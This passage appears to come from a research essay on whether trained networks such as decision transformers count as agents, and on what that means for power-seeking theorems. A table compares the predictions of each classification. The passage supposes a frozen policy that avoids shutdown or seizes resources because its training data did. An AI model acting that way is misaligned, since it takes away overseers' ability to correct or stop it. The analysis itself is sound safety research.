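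Chance weakens the link further. Turner and Tadepalli prove their broadest result for systems whose choices depend only on the average utility of each option, and the altered payoffs show that an ideal predictor isn't one of them. It might still be retargetable in a particular game, but someone would have to check that game directly. Even where the theorem applies, its result is a count of possible reward functions, which doesn't give the probability that developers will choose one that favours power.

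### What each classification predicts

The classifications make different predictions about the same trained network:

| Classification | Power-seeking | Changed incentives | Targets above every record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device with frozen weights | Where recorded actors with similar returns sought power | No response unless the input leads to different recorded behaviour | Depends on inductive bias |
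| Agent aiming for the target return | When power makes the requested return more likely | Responds if the chance of earning that return changes | Takes growing risks to get closer |
| Agent maximising return | Whenever power raises the average return, at any target | Responds whenever a different action becomes best | Acts as it does at any other target |
| Loop with retraining and a person choosing targets | Can increase over successive rounds if it pays | Responds after new data or a new target | The person can lower the target if results are poor |

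The two kinds of agent are assumed to learn about the changed incentives. A frozen network can receive that information only through its input.

A system classified as "not an agent" can still be unsafe. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a frozen policy that had learned to avoid shutdown would not be an agent if it kept doing so after shutdown stopped affecting its reward. Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the policy it produces. A frozen decision transformer could likewise seize resources because the successful people in its data did, without adapting to anything. The altered-payoff test would show whether the behaviour stopped when it no longer increased reward, but not whether the policy had the behaviour before the change.
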